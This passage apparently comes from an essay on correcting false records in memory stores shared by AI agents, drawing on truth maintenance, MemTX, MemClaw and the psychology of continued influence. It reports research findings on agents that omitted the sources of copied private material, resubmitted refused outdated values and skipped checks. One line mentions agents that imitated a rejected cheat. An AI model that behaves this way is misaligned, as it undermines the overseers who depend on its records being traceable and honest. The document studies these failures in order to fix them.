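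An agent can catch such a record at the time of use only by checking it against something outside the store. GitHub considered a service that would tidy Copilot's memories in advance, but decided it would be complex and expensive. Instead, it has agents check the cited code, because it reasoned that a fact about code is hard to find but easy to verify. A lightly guarded store can still be worth having. In a trial with real developers, 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes were merged when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Those agents could check the code directly, though, while an agent that reads about a warehouse closure would have to find someone who could confirm it.

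## Removing a false memory after others have relied on it

Every admission rule lets some false claims through. By the time someone notices one, other agents may have reworded it, summarised it, drawn conclusions from it and acted on them. Deleting the original record does not undo any of this.

Suppose an engineer learns on 10 June that the test server was restarting when the disputes agent's 12 MB upload failed. The failure wasn't evidence of a 10 MB limit, so she deletes the disputes agent's note. But the sign-up agent's note about a "10 MB upload limit" is still in the store, and the next agent that looks for advice on large files will find it.

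Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. They describe rollback, which undoes a bad change and its effects, as the rarest capability.

### What rests on the 10 MB claim

A dependency graph shows which records and actions depend on which others. Suppose a fourth agent relied on two notes, one from the sign-up agent and one from the reports agent, to write a help page telling merchants to split large files.

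Suppose a 12 MB upload fails, and an agent wrongly records in shared memory that "the payments service rejects files over 10 MB." The sign-up agent relies on this memory and splits its documents. A second memory, "Payments service has a 10 MB upload limit," is derived from the first, and a help page based on it tells users to "split files over 10 MB." Deleting the first memory would not remove the second, correct the help page, or rejoin the documents that the sign-up agent has already split.

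Some uploads failed on slow connections
  └─> "Uploads over 10 MB sometimes fail on slow connections"
        └─> Help page: "Split files over 10 MB"

Two 7 MB uploads succeeded
  └─> "Splitting larger files works"
```

When the engineer withdraws the disputes agent's note, the sign-up agent's claim about a limit should go too, because nothing else supports it. The reports agent's note stays, since it came from that agent's own uploads. The help page has two supports, so it appears twice in the graph, and it can stay because the second support remains.

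"Splitting larger files works" also remains true, because the two 7 MB files did go through. But the sign-up agent wrote this sentence and the false one in a single record. A store that can only keep or delete whole records will either lose the true statement or keep the false one.

Nobody can undo the split. It did no harm here, but if the help page had led a merchant to give up on sending a large file, someone would have to write to them.

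### Keeping the reasons for each belief

The computer scientist Jon Doyle published a method for this kind of withdrawal in 1979, in *A Truth Maintenance System*. His program worked alongside another program that did the reasoning. Whenever the reasoning program reached a conclusion, Doyle's program stored it with a justification, which listed what the conclusion depended on. A belief could have several justifications. The program labelled each belief "in" if it currently had good support and "out" if it did not:

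a belief is in if, for at least one of its justifications, every belief the justification requires is in and every belief it rules out is out.

The second part of the rule allows a belief to depend on the absence of another. For example, the assumption that the live service has the same limit as the test version could hold only if the test version's limit has been measured and there is no separate measurement for the live service. As soon as someone measures the live service, the assumption is no longer held.

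To withdraw a belief, the program provisionally withdraws everything that depends on it, then checks whether each dependent belief has other support. In the example, it withdraws the help page, then restores it because of the reports agent's note. The program keeps withdrawn beliefs in storage with their justifications, so if the engineer turns out to be wrong about the restart, it can restore them without repeating the reasoning.

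Write-back can cause simpler methods to keep false memories. Suppose the disputes agent reads the sign-up agent's note and cites it as confirmation of its own. Each note now supports the other. A program that only checked whether a belief had any justification left would keep both, even after the engineer had explained away the failed upload. Doyle's program did not accept circular support, so it would remove both notes.

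Truth maintenance doesn't identify which belief is false. It also depends on complete justifications, which Doyle's program got from the reasoning program at every step. A language model can write a sentence without listing what it relied on, and any list it provides may be wrong.

### Withdrawing a committed belief

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, combined recorded dependencies with transactions, which databases use to accept or reject a group of changes together. In MemTX, an agent first saves a claim as a draft, which other agents normally can't see, and declares which records it came from. The software then checks four things:

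- The writer is confident enough, or the source is highly trusted.
- The claim is valid at the current time.
- It doesn't conflict with an existing record that should take priority.
- Nobody is withdrawing a record it came from.

If a draft passes, MemTX commits it to the store. While a draft is pending, MemTX blocks irreversible actions such as refunds and emails.

When an agent revokes a committed record, MemTX follows the declared links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and sets aside summaries and shared copies until an agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It logs an obligation to undo each reversible action, but can only log that an irreversible action happened.

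Unlike Doyle's program, MemTX deactivates every descendant, including those with other support. It would take down the merchants' help page, and an agent would have to write it again from the reports agent's note. This approach is cautious, but the rewriting may not happen. In two of the hardest test cases, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the correct final belief was never rebuilt.

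Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five language models on 90 scenarios, 60 with an error to catch and 30 without, so a system that blocked everything would have scored badly. A separate test replayed the beliefs each system had committed in 24 refund decisions. Cordon, which wraps agents' actions in transactions, was the closest competitor after the researchers added MemTX's kind of revocation to it.

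| | Cordon | Cordon with revocation | MemTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios handled correctly | 58–67% | 68–83% | 76–96% |
| Rollback score | 83% | 96–100% | 96–100% |
| Refund decisions that caused harm | 29–50% | 17–25% | 0% |

*Range across the five models.*

Cordon scored 83% on rollback even though it could not withdraw derived records. This is probably because only one of the six kinds of scenario tested rollback, so only the last 17 points of the scale are informative. Cordon with revocation did as well as MemTX on those points, so MemTX's advantage in preventing harm must come largely from its other checks. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, Cordon with revocation handled slightly more scenarios correctly than MemTX (78% against 76%), but a quarter of its refund decisions still caused harm.

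The researchers also used a program to check 5.5 million possible states of a small store, and it found none in which a record stayed active after the software had revoked one it was derived from. This is strong evidence that MemTX follows the links it has, but it does not show what happens when links are missing.

In the harder tests, MemTX failed where links were missing. In one group of cases, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. Every model failed all of these cases, both with MemTX and with the eight other systems. GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the material came from, much as agents in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark left out shared records they had been told to name.

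Agents also sometimes resubmitted an outdated value that MemTX had refused, and because it arrived in a new transaction, the software no longer recognised it as late. With three of the five models, no system stopped this. The engineer could have the same problem if an agent still has the 10 MB limit in its own notes and writes it back the next day.

### Replacing an outdated record

MemClaw handles the narrower case where a new record contradicts an old one about the same property of the same thing. Its detector compares the two values, marks the older record as outdated and links the newer one to it.

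Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw with 200 pairs of contradictory records. Both records entered the store in 90 pairs, and in each of these MemClaw marked the older record as outdated within about six seconds. But it replaced a record in only 98 of the 200 cases, and eight of those replacements involved a record from a different pair.

The fault lay in MemClaw's near-duplicate filter, which rejected 206 of the 400 records before the contradiction detector could compare them. Corrections are especially likely to be rejected this way, because a correction such as "rejects files over 50 MB" looks almost identical to the original "rejects files over 10 MB". Margalit and colleagues, who were testing their own product, propose checking for contradictions before filtering out near-duplicates. The rejection rate may be lower in ordinary use, since their test sentences resembled one another more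 than real notes might.

The test covered only the two records in each pair, not any summary or decision based on the outdated one. MemClaw stores links between records, and following a chain of four takes about 1.2 seconds, but someone still has to follow the links and decide what to withdraw.

### Corrections that nobody opens

A store could leave derived records unchanged and rely on agents to check the sources. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether agents do this. Each agent inherited six one-line memories about a business with declining results, and could look up the sources of two before deciding what to do. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and must not be used again. A later record had withdrawn that finding, and agents would see this if they looked up the memory's source.

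Agents checked the memory containing a prohibition in 20% of cases, less often than if they had picked two memories at random (33%). When the same memory contained no prohibition, they checked it 67% of the time. The agents seem to have treated a firm prohibition as settled.

In 77% of cases where a prohibition had been withdrawn, the agents' decisions followed the old memory. All 32 agents that had looked up the source made decisions that matched the current record, compared with only two of the 118 that hadn't. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with the relevant source, the share of decisions that matched the current record rose from 23% to 97%. The same change raised it from 37% to 99% in ten other models.

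Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory didn't help, because several sources had changed and the dates didn't show which change mattered. A one-sentence instruction to prioritize checking memories that limited one of the agents' current options worked much better. In Nakayashiki's test on a store with three prohibitions, it raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

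This result somewhat overstates the instruction's benefit, because the outdated prohibition always concerned the most tempting option. If many prohibitions were relevant and most were still valid, an agent could use up its checks before reaching the outdated one. Agents that could check four of the six memories found the withdrawn prohibition 89% of the time without any instruction, so the problem arises mainly when checks are scarce, as they usually will be in a store with thousands of records.

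### When people remember the correction

People can read and remember a correction but still reason from the false claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the best-known experiment, by Johnson and Seifert in 1994, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. Over 90% of participants still referred to the paint or gas at least once when answering questions about the fire.

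Some people might suspect flammable materials in any warehouse fire, so the experiment needs a comparison group. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated it with 44 French speakers, about half of whom never read the claim about paint and gas. Participants divided 60 points among possible explanations. Those who had read the retracted claim gave 21.7 points to explanations based on it, and the others gave 15.8, although both groups remembered the story equally well. The effect was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the original experiment, but the sample was too small to measure it precisely.

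*Memory and Discredited Information*, by Johnson and Seifert, says earlier research explained the effect as an editing problem, because people have already drawn inferences from the false claim and can't trace and change them all. This closely resembles the problem in a shared store. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears when the correction comes immediately, before people have had much time to draw inferences.

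The false claim about paint and gas is also the only explanation for the fire, and people seem to prefer a doubtful explanation to none. In another paper, Johnson and Seifert found that discredited information kept its influence when it supplied a cause, but not when the text mentioned it only incidentally. The effect is less reliable for judgements of character. In *Did he or didn't he?*, a retracted accusation still affected people's impressions of someone in only one of three experiments, and the effect there was small.

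If false information persists because withdrawing it leaves a gap in the story, a correction should work better when it offers another explanation. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, gave students a story about a minibus accident that first described the passengers as elderly. When asked later to choose from three age groups, 38.1% of students still chose "elderly" if the correction had only withdrawn this detail, compared with 6.7% if it had added that the passengers were schoolchildren.

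That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a student who had dropped the false detail with nothing to replace it would still guess "elderly" about a third of the time. The students' answers in their own words are better evidence. On average, 0.81 of six answers referred to elderly passengers after the bare withdrawal, compared with 0.20 after the fuller correction. In a second story, about a burglary, the alternative again reduced references to the false detail. On a direct question about that detail, only 2% of students answered wrongly if the correction had named it, with or without the alternative. If the correction had only hinted at the detail, the alternative cut wrong answers from 66% to 15%.

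It also helps to repeat the false claim while correcting it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which such reminders reduced the false claim's influence, probably because readers could see exactly what had changed. In Kan and colleagues' first story, a vague correction that offered no alternative had no effect, and 96% of students still chose "elderly".

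The source of a claim or its retraction can also matter. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a news report in which a journalist or a blogger made a claim and another source retracted it. Claims from journalists had more lasting influence, and retractions from journalists worked better, but only when readers learned who the source was before reading the statement rather than after.

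These findings suggest that the engineer should replace the 10 MB note with a correction instead of silently deleting it. She could write, "An earlier note gave a 10 MB limit. It came from one upload that failed because the test server was restarting." An agent that finds the old limit in its own files could see that the correction contradicts it. The explanation would also keep another agent that reads the upload log from making the same guess. Keeping the false claim visible carries some risk, because a third of the agents that saw a rejected cheat in Vaid's experiment went on to cheat.

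However, agents and people seem to fail at different points. Many of the people in these experiments had read and remembered the correction but didn't fully apply it. Nakayashiki's agents usually didn't open the correction, but nearly always applied it when they did. The agents had a simpler task, with the current record clearly marked, so they might do worse when a false claim is part of a long explanation.

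### Recording dependencies or starting again

Truth maintenance, MemTX and a search through MemClaw's links can follow only the dependencies that someone recorded. Recording dependencies takes fairly little extra time and text, but getting a complete list is difficult. MemTX took no longer than the systems it was compared with, and with three of the five models it used more text than any of them, by at most 14%.

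Instead of relying on agents' declarations, software could list every record in an agent's context window when it wrote a new one. But this would include many records that made no difference. Suppose agents read ten records for each one they write, and use two of them. If the software lists all ten, each record will have an average of ten listed descendants after one generation and 110 over two, but only about six of the 110 will depend on it. Revoking all 110 would remove far more good records than bad ones.

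Another option is to restore an earlier copy of the whole store, as *MemTxn (2026)* does after a fault. That requires no links, but restoring the copy from before 14 May would also erase nearly a month of correct notes.

The engineer could instead rebuild the store from raw logs, if they were kept. If 5,000 sessions had each left 20,000 tokens of logs (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a model would have to reread 100 million tokens to remove one false claim. The model might also repeat the mistake, because the log of the failed upload hasn't changed.

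The reliable approach that takes the least work is probably to combine automatic logging with a targeted review. Software logs every read and produces a list of suspect records. A model or a person then checks the logs for only those 110 records and withdraws the ones that have no other support. This would still miss an agent that heard about the 10 MB limit in a chat and saved it in its own files, because that agent never read the record in the shared store.
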